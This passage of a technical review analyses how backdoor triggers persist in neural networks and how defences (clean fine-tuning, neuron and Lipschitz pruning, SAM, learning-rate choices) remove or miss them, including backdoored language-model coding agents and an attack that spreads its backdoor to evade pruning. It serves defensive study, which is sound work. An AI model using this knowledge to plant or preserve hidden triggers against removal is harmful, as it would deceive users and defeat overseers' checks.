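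The source of the clean images matters. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on images from the original training set, which the model had probably already fitted well. Unseen images should provide more gradient, since the model still misclassifies about 7% of the test set. Wu and Wang (*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, 2021) set aside 10% of the training images before training their backdoored models. Fine-tuning on 500 of these at a learning rate of 0.01, the rate Zhu and colleagues used, reduced the ASR of their Blended attack from 100% to 47.17%. This fits the explanation, although Wu and Wang used a different trigger and number of steps.

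Fine-pruning, introduced in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), removes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean images and then fine-tunes the remaining network. When Zhu and colleagues pruned their Blended model, clean accuracy fell to 81.25% and the ASR stayed at 99.31%. Because the pruned network no longer fitted clean images well, the clean loss had a larger gradient. Fine-tuning then restored clean accuracy to 92.57% and reduced the ASR to 8.32%, compared with 82.22% for fine-tuning alone. Results for the low-frequency attack and SSBA followed the same pattern. For the label-consistent attack, however, pruning first led to a final ASR of 78.72%, compared with 10.76% for fine-tuning alone. A larger clean gradient evidently helps remove some backdoors but does not always point away from them.

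A second mechanism may help preserve trigger neurons in layers whose outputs pass through a ReLU. Suppose a trigger neuron computes max(0, wa + b), where w = 1, b = −1.2 and the input a is 1 on clean images. On those images the sum is −0.2, so the output is zero and stays zero if w changes slightly. The gradient for w is therefore zero, however badly the network fits the clean data. This mechanism cannot be the main reason for the result in the last convolutional layer, because trigger neurons there received about as much gradient as the others.

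Weight decay shrinks the weights of neurons that receive no gradient, but too slowly to help. In these runs the decay coefficient was 0.0001 and the learning rate was 0.01. Even with momentum multiplying the effect by ten, decay alone shrinks a weight by about 1% over about 1,000 steps.

### Trapped, or hardly pushed

The abstracts of the paper's two versions describe this failure differently. Zhu and colleagues wrote in the first preprint that trigger neurons "fail to escape the local minimum" during fine-tuning, and in the version published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, that these neurons are "only slightly perturbed".

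The later wording fits the evidence better. A local minimum is a property of the loss at a particular setting of all the weights, so a single neuron cannot be in one. A small gradient can also occur on a plateau or a long gentle slope. Showing that the weights were trapped would require testing whether the clean loss rises along every path to a backdoor-free solution, and neither version reports such a test. However, the introduction of the revised ICCV version still describes SAM as helping the model escape "the current local minima".

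The choice of wording affects what one would try next. If the weights are surrounded by regions of higher loss, fine-tuning has to cross them. If the loss is nearly flat around the weights, they only need larger updates, which a higher learning rate or a different loss function might produce.

### Weight norm and TAC

Zhu and colleagues also reported that trigger neurons tend to have large weight norms. They plotted norm against TAC in the last convolutional layer for two variants of BadNets and eight other attacks, all at a 5% poisoning rate. They called the two quantities "highly correlated" in every case but gave no correlation coefficient. Most of the norms lie roughly between 0.2 and 0.4, so the trigger neurons are at the upper end of a fairly narrow range. This correlation motivated FT-SAM, which perturbs large weights more than small ones.

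They interpret this to mean that neurons with large norms let the trigger's features override the ordinary ones. But part of the correlation may come from the measure itself, because doubling all the weights in a filter doubles its output for every image, and therefore doubles both its norm and its TAC. Even in a benign network, filters with larger norms might respond more to a white square because they respond more to everything. The plots include no benign network, so we cannot use them to separate this effect from one specific to backdoors.

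Li and colleagues make a narrower claim that avoids part of this problem. They found that among filters equally important to the clean task, as measured by the rise in clean loss when each is removed, most of those that serve the backdoor had larger norms. Weight decay could explain this, because it shrinks weights that do not help reduce the training loss. A filter that keeps a large norm while contributing little to clean accuracy is therefore probably doing something else. If so, the correlation depends on how the attacker trained the network and could be weaker in a model trained with little weight decay.

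### Neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights

A defender who lacks the trigger can still look for neurons that behave oddly when their weights change. Wu and Wang multiply the weights of each neuron k by 1 + δ_k and its bias by 1 + ξ_k, then search for the values of δ_k and ξ_k between −ε and ε that together raise the clean loss most.

They applied this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one benign, one backdoored with BadNets and one with the Dynamic attack. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one. Most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The benign network's errors did not favour that class.

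For example, raising w by 40%, from 1 to 1.4, in the ReLU neuron described above changes the sum on clean images from −0.2 to 0.2. The neuron then switches on as if the trigger were present and pushes the prediction towards the target class.

Adversarial neuron pruning turns the search into a defence. It gives each neuron a mask m_k between 0 and 1 and chooses the masks to minimize

αL_c(masked network) + (1 − α)L_c(masked network under the worst perturbation)

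The method then sets to zero any neuron whose mask ends up below a threshold. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with eleven million weights, so 500 clean images are enough to fit the masks.

Zheng and colleagues instead measure how sensitive each channel is to the input. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in its activations and the change in the image. The exact value is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound, which multiplies the norm of the channel's filter by the largest stretching factors of all earlier layers. In a BadNets model, most channels with extremely high TAC also had an abnormally high bound. Unlike TAC, the bound depends only on the weights, so a defender can compute it without the trigger or any data.

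### How this differs from a sharp loss

A network with sensitive neurons need not be in a sharp minimum. The three measures change different things by different amounts:

| Measure | What changes | Size of the change | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | All weights together, in any direction | Vanishingly small | Curvature of the loss |
| Adversarial neuron perturbation | Each neuron's weights, by a common factor | Up to a fixed percentage, such as 40% | Rise in the clean loss |
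| Channel Lipschitz constant | The input image | Any size | Greatest relative change in one channel |

At a minimum, scaling one neuron's weights w by a factor of 1 + δ, for small δ, raises the loss by about ½δ²wᵀHw, where H is the block of the Hessian for those weights. This increase grows with both the curvature along w and the square of the weight norm, so a neuron with large weights can be sensitive to scaling even when the curvature is modest. The direction of highest curvature may combine weights from many neurons in proportions that scaling each neuron as a whole would not reproduce.

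For larger changes, the two measures can give opposite results. The switched-off ReLU neuron adds nothing to the gradient or the Hessian on clean images, so the clean loss is perfectly flat in that direction, but a 40% change turns the neuron on. Most backdoored models can therefore have the relatively flat clean landscapes that Wu and colleagues found and still contain neurons that react strongly to Wu and Wang's perturbations.

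Relative perturbations also avoid the rescaling objection to sharpness. Such a rescaling changes the Hessian's eigenvalues, but a 40% change to a neuron still has the same effect on the output.

The channel Lipschitz constant is less closely related to sharpness, because it describes how one channel's output changes when the image changes and does not involve labels or a loss.

### Pruning as a test of cause

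If a few neurons carry the backdoor, deleting them should remove it. Zheng and colleagues' method comes close to directly testing the claim about large norms. It merges each filter with the batch normalization that follows it, then deletes every channel whose Lipschitz bound is more than three standard deviations above its layer's mean. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so ranking them by this bound is equivalent to ranking them by the spectral norm of their own filters, the largest factor by which a filter's weight matrix can stretch an input. For a 3 by 3 filter, the spectral norm is between one third of the ordinary weight norm and the full weight norm.

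The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after pruning alone, first from each method's original paper and then from Zhu and colleagues' tests. A dash means the original paper has no CIFAR-10 result for that attack.

| Attack | Neuron pruning, Wu and Wang | Neuron pruning, Zhu and colleagues | Lipschitz pruning, Zheng and colleagues | Lipschitz pruning, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45% | 3.83% | 1.38% | 83.64% |
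| Blended | 0.46% | 57.38% | 1.90% | 97.49% |
| Label-consistent | 3.98% | 0.18% | 2.84% | 0.00% |
| Dynamic | 0.88% | 11.10% | 9.88% | 11.97% |
| WaNet | – | 1.54% | 0.56% | 2.09% |
| Trojan | – | 84.82% | 2.06% | 99.99% |
| SIG | 0.28% | 97.24% | – | 99.58% |
| Low-frequency | – | 26.38% | – | 99.02% |
| SSBA | – | 16.18% | – | 12.68% |

The original results are strong evidence that particular neurons are necessary for the backdoor. Wu and Wang deleted neurons and left the remaining weights unchanged, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.47 percentage points on average. Against their Blended attack, they deleted 233 neurons, about 5% of the total. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced the ASR to 0.43%.

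Zhu and colleagues' tests show that the same criteria can miss the trigger neurons in other models. For Lipschitz pruning, the two sets of results agree on WaNet, Dynamic and the label-consistent attack, and conflict sharply on BadNets, Blended and Trojan. Several differences could be responsible:

- Zheng and colleagues used ResNet-18. PreAct-ResNet18 arranges convolution and normalization in a different order, which may upset the merging step.
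- The best cutoff varies between architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend three to four standard deviations in general but found that VGG-16, another convolutional design, needed about nine.
- Zheng and colleagues trained their backdoored models at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.01 and described this as the rate used in the original training, so their models probably learned the backdoor with steps a tenth as large.
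- Wu and Wang's Blended trigger was random noise, while Zhu and colleagues used a faint picture of Hello Kitty.

Li and colleagues tested weight norm more directly. They fitted a mask for each filter while penalizing the total norm of the filters that remained, which removed large filters unless the clean task needed them. This was enough to remove BadNets and WaNet, but it did not fully remove LIRA or DFST, an attack that plants its trigger in the network's internal features. Li and colleagues suggest that the filters serving these two backdoors may be small and hard to tell apart from filters that do nothing. Their full method first trains the network to do worse on clean images, which shrinks the clean filters and exposes the others. With this step, the ASR was still 9.72% for LIRA and 20.40% for DFST.

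Zhu and colleagues reduced weight norms without deleting anything by adding a penalty of γ‖w‖² to the fine-tuning loss. On the Blended model, γ = 0.001 left the ASR at 74.13%, while γ = 0.005 reduced it to 7.73% with a clean accuracy of 91.80%. For the low-frequency attack, the ASR was still 33.13% at γ = 0.005 and 13.59% at γ = 0.01. Smaller weights therefore weaken these backdoors, but the penalty shrinks every weight and also worsens the fit to clean images, so it does not isolate the role of the large trigger neurons.

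A large norm thus helps identify trigger neurons in some models, but a backdoor can exist without large-norm neurons. It also does not have to depend on a few prominent neurons. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an attack that repeatedly prunes such neurons during training, which spreads the backdoor across the network.

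## How learning rate, optimizer and flatness affect the learning of a trigger

Trigger neurons form while the network fits the attacker's data, so the training settings can affect how well it learns the trigger. A large learning rate can delay the learning of a small patch, although the clearest experiment used a patch that differs from a trigger in important ways. Training with SAM makes networks respond more strongly to triggers, even though one might expect it to keep backdoors out. The evidence on SGD and Adam is weaker because the main comparison changed other settings along with the optimizer.

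### A patch learned early or late

Networks often generalize better when training starts with a large learning rate, even though a small one reduces the loss faster at first. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) suspected that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns different patterns. To test this, they added a 7 by 7 pixel patch to the centre of CIFAR-10 images and trained a wide residual network on them for 60 epochs.

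All the patches shared one random pattern, with a small variation that depended on the image's class, so a network could learn to identify the class from the patch alone. Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never had a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 was loaded, there was an 80% chance that the patch was added to the image and a 20% chance that the patch appeared without the image.

| Training | Accuracy on data with patches | Accuracy on clean images |
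|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1, then 0.004 from epoch 30 | 95.35% | 87.61% |
| Learning rate 0.004 throughout | 92.83% | 69.89% |
| Learning rate 0.004, with noise inside the network until epoch 30 | 94.43% | 81.36% |

The network trained at the small learning rate learned the patch very quickly. The network that started at 0.1 learned it only after the rate dropped at epoch 30. The third network also learned it only after epoch 30, although its learning rate never changed, which suggests that noise at least partly explains the delay.

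Learning the patch early reduced what the network learned from the images themselves. When Li, Wei and Ma trained at the small rate, accuracy was 65% with only 10,000 clean images and 83% with the full clean dataset. The 69.89% in the table is much closer to 65%, as if the network had learned mostly from the images without patches. With the large initial rate, the corresponding accuracies were 76% and 90%, and the 87.61% in the table is close to 90%.

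### Why the learning rate changes the order

Once a network can predict the label from the patch, it does so with near certainty, so patched images then provide little gradient for learning anything else.

A large learning rate delays the learning of an easily memorized pattern by making the weights noisy. Li, Wei and Ma prove a version of this effect for a two-layer ReLU network trained with random noise in its gradients. Their pattern takes three forms, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where ζ is much smaller than z. No linear classifier can separate the two classes, because z has one label and the forms on either side of it have the other. The network needs neurons that switch on for z + ζ or z − ζ but stay off for z.

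For example, let z = (1, 0) and ζ = (0, 0.01). A ReLU neuron with weights (−0.5, 100) has a weighted sum of −0.5 for z and 0.5 for z + ζ, so it activates only for z + ζ. If noise adds 0.6 to the first weight, the sums become 0.1 and 1.1, and the neuron activates for both. A large learning rate keeps disturbing the weights in this way until the schedule lowers the rate.

The other pattern in the theory represents ordinary image content. A linear classifier can fit it, but it is noisy and takes many examples to learn properly. In the simplified version of the theorem, 20% of the examples contain only this noisy pattern, 20% contain only the memorable one, and 60% contain both. The network with the large initial learning rate learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the data. The network with the small rate learns it from only 20%, because it has already fitted the examples that contain both by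 memorizing the memorable pattern.

The large initial rate multiplies the test error by about √(d/N), ignoring a logarithmic term, where d is the number of input dimensions per pattern and N is the number of training examples. With 100 times as many examples as dimensions, this factor is about 0.1.

### How far the patch resembles a trigger

Like a trigger, the patch is a small addition to an image that a network can use as a shortcut to the label. The experiment differs from a backdoor attack in several ways:

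- The patch appeared in about 80% of the training examples, whereas triggers usually appear in 10% or less.
- The patch always agreed with the true class. Li, Wei and Ma measured accuracy, not whether a patch for one class could override an image of another, so there is no ASR.
- Reading the patch required telling apart small variations on a common pattern. A BadNets network only has to detect whether a white square is present, which depends less on precise weights.
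- Li, Wei and Ma had to tune the strength of the patch so that the networks would not all ignore it or all overfit to it. The delay therefore occurs for a certain range of patches and may not occur for every shortcut.

The mechanism depends most on the agreement between patch and label. In this experiment, the image content and the patch both predict the label, so learning one reduces the gradient for the other. By contrast, a BadNets image of a frog labeled "airplane" keeps producing a large loss until the network learns the trigger or memorizes that image, even if the network has already learned ordinary image content.

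SIG and other attacks that leave labels unchanged resemble the patch experiment more than BadNets does, because the image content already predicts the label. If the same mechanism applies, a large initial learning rate should hinder these attacks more than it hinders BadNets.

Even in the patch experiment, the large learning rate only delayed learning of the patch. The network that started at 0.1 finished with higher accuracy on data with patches than on clean images, so it was using the patch by the end. Since ordinary schedules lower the learning rate, a network can still learn a trigger later that it ignored at first. Attacks can also succeed when the initial rate is high. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) trained networks from scratch at an initial rate of 0.1, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, and a clean-label trigger attack succeeded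 86% of the time.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested the effect of learning rate directly. They fine-tuned a network already trained on clean images, using poisoned data and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.00001, and the ASR was above 99% every time. With every result so close to 100%, the sweep cannot reveal moderate differences in how easily the network learns the trigger. A more sensitive test would train from scratch at a lower poisoning rate, such as the 0.5% at which BadNets succeeded only about half the time in the benchmark.

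### How quickly networks learn real triggers

Wu and colleagues tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images during training for BadNets, Blended and SIG. In most cases the poisoned loss fell faster, especially with a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger. The exception was BadNets, whose poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, although its final ASR was high. Wu and colleagues suggest that data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, interferes with its small patch trigger.

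For the Blended attack, they also measured how well the gradients from different images agree. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio of a weight is the square of its mean gradient across images, divided by the variance of that gradient. If three images give gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the ratio is 150. If they give −1, 1 and 3, the mean is still 1 but the ratio is 0.375.

Wu and colleagues found that this ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tested, particularly early in training. They attribute this to the labels, since all the poisoned images push the network towards one class, while clean images push it towards ten. The gradients from poisoned images were also larger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned images for these strong, consistent gradients to dominate the updates.

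These measurements suggest that the delay in the patch experiment may not apply to a trigger such as Blended. Minibatch noise comes from differences between examples' gradients, so a signal that is consistent across poisoned images should withstand more of it. Wu and colleagues varied the trigger and the poisoning rate in these experiments, but not the learning rate, so its effect is an inference.

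### Why a backdoored solution can lie close to a clean one

A network can also learn a trigger without moving far from a clean solution. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) explain why this is possible for a network already at a minimum of the clean loss.

Let H be the Hessian of the clean loss at that minimum and g the gradient of the poisoned loss there. Let r be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. After a small shift δ in the weights, the combined loss changes by approximately

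½δᵀHδ + r gᵀδ

The first term is the cost of moving away from the clean minimum. The second is the change in the poisoned loss, weighted by the amount of poisoned data. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ + rg = 0, so the new minimum is at

δ = −rH⁻¹g

With a single weight, the shift is −rg/λ, where λ is the curvature. Suppose r = 0.1 and g = −5. The weight moves by 0.01 if λ = 50 and by 0.1 if λ = 5. The network therefore adapts to the trigger mainly by moving in directions where the clean loss is flat.

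To bound the distance, suppose that the backdoor works once the poisoned loss has fallen by an amount D. Moving in the direction of δ lowers this loss at a rate of ‖g‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. The required distance is then at most about

D / (‖g‖ cos φ)

If D = 2, ‖g‖ = 10 and cos φ = 0.5, a shift of length 0.4 is enough. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues show for logistic regression that the required shift is small when the trigger is strong enough and lies in a part of the input that normally varies little. A bright patch in a usually blank corner is one such trigger. These formulas are local approximations, and a deep network's loss could change shape before the shift is large enough for the backdoor to work.

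They then argue that SGD will tend to stay near the first backdoored solution it reaches, citing an earlier result that the time needed to reach a distant minimum grows exponentially with distance. The time needed to escape a minimum is also exponential, with an exponent proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the exponent is 10, doubling the learning rate halves it to 5 and makes escape about 150 times faster. A large enough learning rate could therefore move the network away from the nearby solution, but a more distant minimum of the same poisoned loss would probably contain the backdoor too.

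The experiments with BadNets on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-34. In the table, distance is the length of the difference between the backdoored model's weights and those of one particular clean model.

| Starting weights and data | ASR | Clean accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, 640 images | 97.63% | 93.58% | 1.51 |
| Clean model, full dataset | 99.35% | 94.79% | 2.11 |
| Random weights, full dataset | 99.57% | 94.74% | 44.10 |

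The argument therefore applies to tuning a clean model, not to ordinary training from random weights. The distance of 44.10 does not measure how much the backdoor changed the network, because two clean models trained from different random weights would probably also be far apart. But when Zhang, Lyu and colleagues started from random weights and penalized distance from the clean model, they reached an ASR of 97.89% at a distance of only 1.45. This shows that there is a backdoored solution near the clean model, even if ordinary training does not find it.

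This matters for the claim that backdoors sit in sharp minima. If the clean Hessian changes little over such a short distance, the clean loss will be about as sharp around the backdoored weights as around the original ones. A short distance does not guarantee this, but it makes it harder to argue that learning a trigger must sharpen the clean loss.

The BadNets backdoor was also harder to remove when training started from a clean model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images removed it completely from the network trained from random weights, but only partly from the one tuned from the clean model.

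### Training on poisoned data with SAM

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that SAM, an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss landscape, strengthens the network's response to the trigger. This suggests that backdoored minima are not always sharp, since SAM should tend to avoid them if they were. They use the stronger response to find poisoned images in a dataset. The defender trains a network on the suspect data with SAM and then looks for images with unusual internal features, which are easier to spot when the network responds very differently to triggered and clean images.

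They first showed that detection works better when the trigger has a stronger effect on the network. Across several attacks and poisoning rates, the average TAC of the two most responsive neurons correlated with detection performance at 0.71. They then looked for a training method that would increase the trigger's effect, because a defender cannot strengthen an unknown trigger directly.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, and SAM with a radius of ρ = 0.1. Compared with ordinary training, SAM raised the TAC of the most responsive neurons and could lower it for neurons unrelated to the trigger. It also increased the weight norms of neurons with high TAC. Poisoned and clean images became easier to separate. The silhouette coefficient, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, rose from 0.19 to 0.32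 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA.

The full method also rescales the features, because SAM increases the variation among clean images of the same class. The table shows the effects of SAM and rescaling separately, measured by the share of poisoned images found by two methods that look for anomalous features.

| Detection method and attack | Ordinary training | SAM only | Rescaling only | Both |
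|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature, BadNets | 70.8% | 86.0% | 72.8% | 92.3% |
| Spectral Signature, Blended | 32.9% | 90.6% | 60.4% | 94.6% |
| Beatrix, BadNets | 56.6% | 98.4% | 67.0% | 98.8% |
| Beatrix, Blended | 5.0% | 79.8% | 27.1% | 99.8% |

SAM accounts for most of the improvement, and in these four cases it did not increase the share of clean images wrongly flagged. The full method did not help every detector. With activation clustering, which groups images by their features, the share of clean images flagged in the BadNets dataset rose from 0.1% to 13.3%, or about 6,300 images, more than twice the number of poisoned ones.

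These results are about neuron responses and detection, so they do not show that SAM raises the attack success rate. A network trained without SAM may already classify nearly all triggered images as the target class, so SAM can strengthen the response to the trigger without changing many predictions.

### Why a preference for flatness does not keep triggers out

SAM's training loss includes the poisoned images, which a network that ignores the trigger fits badly. Suppose such a network gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.0001. Its loss on each triggered image is then about 9.2, which at a 5% poisoning rate adds 0.46 to the average training loss. Ignoring the trigger would therefore lower SAM's objective only if learning it increased sharpness, the rise in loss at nearby weights, by more than 0.46.

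The networks trained with SAM learned triggers, although a rough estimate suggests that SAM should have steered training away from them. Karim and colleagues' BadNets model had a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 573.8. If the loss were a parabola out to SAM's radius of 0.1, that curvature would raise the loss by about 2.9. Flatter backdoored solutions may have been available, or a parabola may be a poor approximation at that distance.

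A simple example shows how SAM can strengthen a trigger. Suppose the network's confidence in the attacker's label depends on one weight w through the loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 3, the gradient's size is 0.047. With ρ = 0.1, SAM takes its gradient at w = 2.9, where the size is 0.052, so it increases the original weight by about 10% more than SGD does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for a two-layer ReLU network. A SAM step on a poisoned image increases a neuron's response to that image more than an SGD step does, provided the neuron is active and its output pushes strongly enough towards the attacker's label. The proof considers one poisoned image at a time. At a 5% poisoning rate, a minibatch of 128 would contain only about six poisoned images, and the clean images would also affect the direction of SAM's ascent step.

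The sharpness of the poisoned loss does not seem to determine whether SAM improves backdoor detection. Wu and colleagues found this loss flat for some attacks and sharp for others, including BadNets, SSBA and WaNet. SAM with feature rescaling still improved Spectral Signature's detection of all three. For WaNet, the share of poisoned images found rose from 71.1% to 86.0%.

FT-SAM has the opposite effect on trigger neurons, reducing their weight norms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. FT-SAM trains only on clean images, so keeping the trigger does not lower its loss.

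### SGD, Adam and data augmentation

Schwarzschild and colleagues are the main source for the claim that networks trained with SGD are harder to poison than those trained with Adam. They re-created four attacks under the original papers' conditions, then changed the training settings. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, have no trigger and are designed to make the network misclassify one particular test image. The other two are trigger attacks whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

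The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each attack succeeded. Normalization puts the pixel values on a standard scale, and augmentation here means random crops and horizontal flips.

| Attack | Original conditions | Normalization, augmentation and Adam | Normalization, augmentation and SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, no trigger | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex polytope, no trigger | 88% | 37% | 12% |
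| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | – | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | – | 11% |

The large drop from the first column to the last is not an effect of the optimizer alone, because augmentation changed too. The last two columns give a better comparison. With augmentation in both, convex polytope succeeded less often with SGD, but feature collision succeeded slightly more often. The difference of 9 percentage points for feature collision is small enough to be chance, given standard errors of about 5 points on each figure. The difference of 25 points for convex polytope is not. (The paper's main text gives 19.09% for convex polytope with SGD, while its appendix gives 12%.)

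Even this comparison changed more than the optimizer. For the AlexNet networks used in the feature-collision test, Adam started at a learning rate of 0.001 and SGD at 0.01, with different schedules. Test accuracy also differed, at 82.36% for Adam and 85.91% for SGD. For the convex polytope attack, the paper describes models pre-trained with Adam but lists only SGD for its pre-trained ResNet-18 models, so it is unclear at which stage the optimizer changed.

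The trigger attacks provide no evidence about Adam because they already used SGD under the original conditions. The hidden-trigger experiment also used normalization from the start, so its drop from 69% to 11% came from augmentation. A corner patch is especially vulnerable to random cropping. A crop that can shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction pushes a 3 by 3 corner patch completely out of the frame about 40% of the time. Flipping moves the patch to the opposite side.

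Augmentation and the choice of network can each easily have a larger effect than the optimizer, although augmentation does not stop every trigger. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, the success rate of the feature collision attack fell from 92% to 4%.

### Matching the steps of SGD and Adam

A fair comparison also has to account for how far each optimizer moves the weights, because SGD's steps shrink with the gradient while Adam's hardly do. If SGD has a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, its steps eventually match Adam's under these conditions:

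| Size of the steady gradient | SGD step | Matching learning rate for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

No single learning rate for Adam can match SGD's updates to all three weights. Experimenters can choose a rate that matches the total length of the update across the network, but the two optimizers will still distribute that update differently among the weights.

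Adam's updates can be much longer than SGD's. If Adam moved each of eleven million weights by 0.001, the update would have a length of about 3.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and a steady gradient of length 1, an SGD update would have a length of 0.1. In practice, gradients vary from batch to batch and often change sign, which makes Adam's steps shorter than this calculation suggests.

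Adam may learn rare triggers relatively well because of how it rescales gradients. Suppose a weight receives a gradient G in one minibatch out of 100 and zero in the others. SGD moves the weight in proportion to its average gradient, G/100. Adam divides the running average of the gradient, about G/100, by the square root of the average squared gradient, about G/10. It therefore moves the weight by about a tenth of its learning rate on average, regardless of G. If such minibatches became four times rarer, SGD's average movement would fall by a factor of four and Adam's by a factor of about two. One would have to test whether this helps Adam learn triggers at low poisoning rates, using matched updates.

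Wang and Zhao set Adam's learning rate a hundred times lower than SGD's to make the steps comparably small. They found little difference between the two optimizers, with an ASR above 99% for both. The factor of a hundred was a rough adjustment that was not based on measured updates.

Neither comparison included AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaling, or Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix similarly large in all its main directions. Muon could amplify a trigger's weak but consistent signal. It would also amplify other weak signals, so the results for SGD and Adam do not show which effect would be larger.

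## How the fine-tuning learning rate erases a trigger

A defender who fine-tunes on clean images never shows the network a trigger, so any damage to the backdoor is a side effect of the weight changes those images cause. A higher learning rate makes those changes larger and often erases backdoors that survive the same training at a lower rate. Researchers have measured this in image classifiers and language models but have done little to establish why it happens. A high enough rate also damages ordinary performance, so a low ASR alone can be misleading.

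### What one clean step does to the backdoor

Each step of plain gradient descent on clean data moves the weights by −η∇L_c. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one such step on the poisoned loss:

L_p(w − η∇L_c) ≈ L_p(w) − η ∇L_p·∇L_c

A training step that improves the fit to clean data weakens the backdoor if the dot product ∇L_p·∇L_c is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. In both cases, the size of the effect grows in proportion to the learning rate η.

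Suppose a network gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 on triggered images, a loss of 0.01, and the overlap stays at −0.02 for 1,000 steps. With η = 0.01, the poisoned loss rises to 0.21, a probability of 0.81, so the attack still works. With η = 0.1, it rises to 2.01, a probability of 0.13, and the attack mostly fails. ASR counts only the predicted labels, so it can stay near 100% as the poisoned loss rises, then drop quickly.

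Zhan and colleagues measured the overlap, divided by the length of the poisoned gradient, in three backdoored language-model coding agents. It was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on clean data then reduced their attack success rates from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. The order matches the formula, since the model whose gradients conflicted least kept the most of its backdoor. But that model also started with the lowest poisoned loss, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations.

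A well-learned backdoor has a small poisoned gradient, so the next term of the expansion may matter as much:

½η² ∇L_cᵀH_p∇L_c

Here H_p is the Hessian of the poisoned loss. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, so a step ten times as long makes it a hundred times larger. It is also larger when the poisoned loss is sharp in the direction of the clean gradient. This is consistent with two results from the earlier sections. Wu and colleagues found a sharp poisoned loss for BadNets and a flat one for Trojan, and Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning erased BadNets but left Trojan intact. However, two attacks are too few to establish a rule, and nobody measured the curvature along the clean gradient.

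### Weights that clean images never use

Both terms contain the clean gradient, so a weight that affects only the poisoned loss is out of reach. Suppose the network computes a score for the attacker's class as

score = a(c + bt)

where c is an ordinary image feature and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the score with respect to b is at. On every clean image t is 0, so b has no gradient, and multiplying zero by a learning rate of 0.1 or 100 still gives zero.

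No optimizer discussed so far changes this. Momentum adds up zeros, and Adam divides zero by its small constant. Minibatch noise doesn't move b either, because every clean image gives it a gradient of zero. SAM perturbs the weights along the clean gradient, so it also leaves b unchanged. Weight decay shrinks b, but only by about 2% in one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 256, even at a learning rate of 0.1 with the same momentum and decay coefficient as before.

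However, the trigger's total effect on the score is ab, and clean images do use a. If a = 2 and b = 5, the trigger adds 10 to the score. If fine-tuning reduces a to 0.5, the trigger adds only 2.5, and the evidence for the true class may outweigh it. Clean fine-tuning can therefore remove a backdoor only where clean and triggered behaviour share weights, whatever the learning rate.

Language models store a separate embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word). When someone fine-tunes a text classifier, an embedding receives a gradient only if its token occurs in the training text. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared triggers in BERT, a language model from 2018. Backdoors faded most when the trigger token also occurred in the clean fine-tuning data, with an average attack success rate below 20% on a spam-detection task.

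### Instability, distance and noise

Where weights are shared, a large learning rate could erase a trigger in at least three ways.

A higher learning rate may erase a trigger by making training unstable. It lowers the maximum curvature at which descent is stable, so it can push the network out of its current valley in the loss landscape. With momentum of 0.9, the limit is 3,800 at a rate of 0.001 but only 38 at 0.1. Karim and colleagues' backdoored models, with largest eigenvalues between 514 and 718, would be stable at the lower rate and unstable at the higher one. But fine-tuning minimizes only the clean loss, which Wu and colleagues found relatively flat in most backdoored models. The network could also settle in another valley that contains the same backdoor. If instability is the cause, removal should begin abruptly at a learning rate that depends on the curvature of the model's clean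 loss, and that loss should jump at the same point.

A simpler explanation is that a higher learning rate moves the weights farther in the same number of steps. When the steps are small, gradient descent follows roughly the same path whatever the learning rate, and the learning rate times the number of steps determines how far along it gets. Fine-tuning at 0.001 for 100 epochs should then do about as much as fine-tuning at 0.1 for one. A defender could make up for a low rate with more epochs, but only while the clean images still produce a useful gradient.

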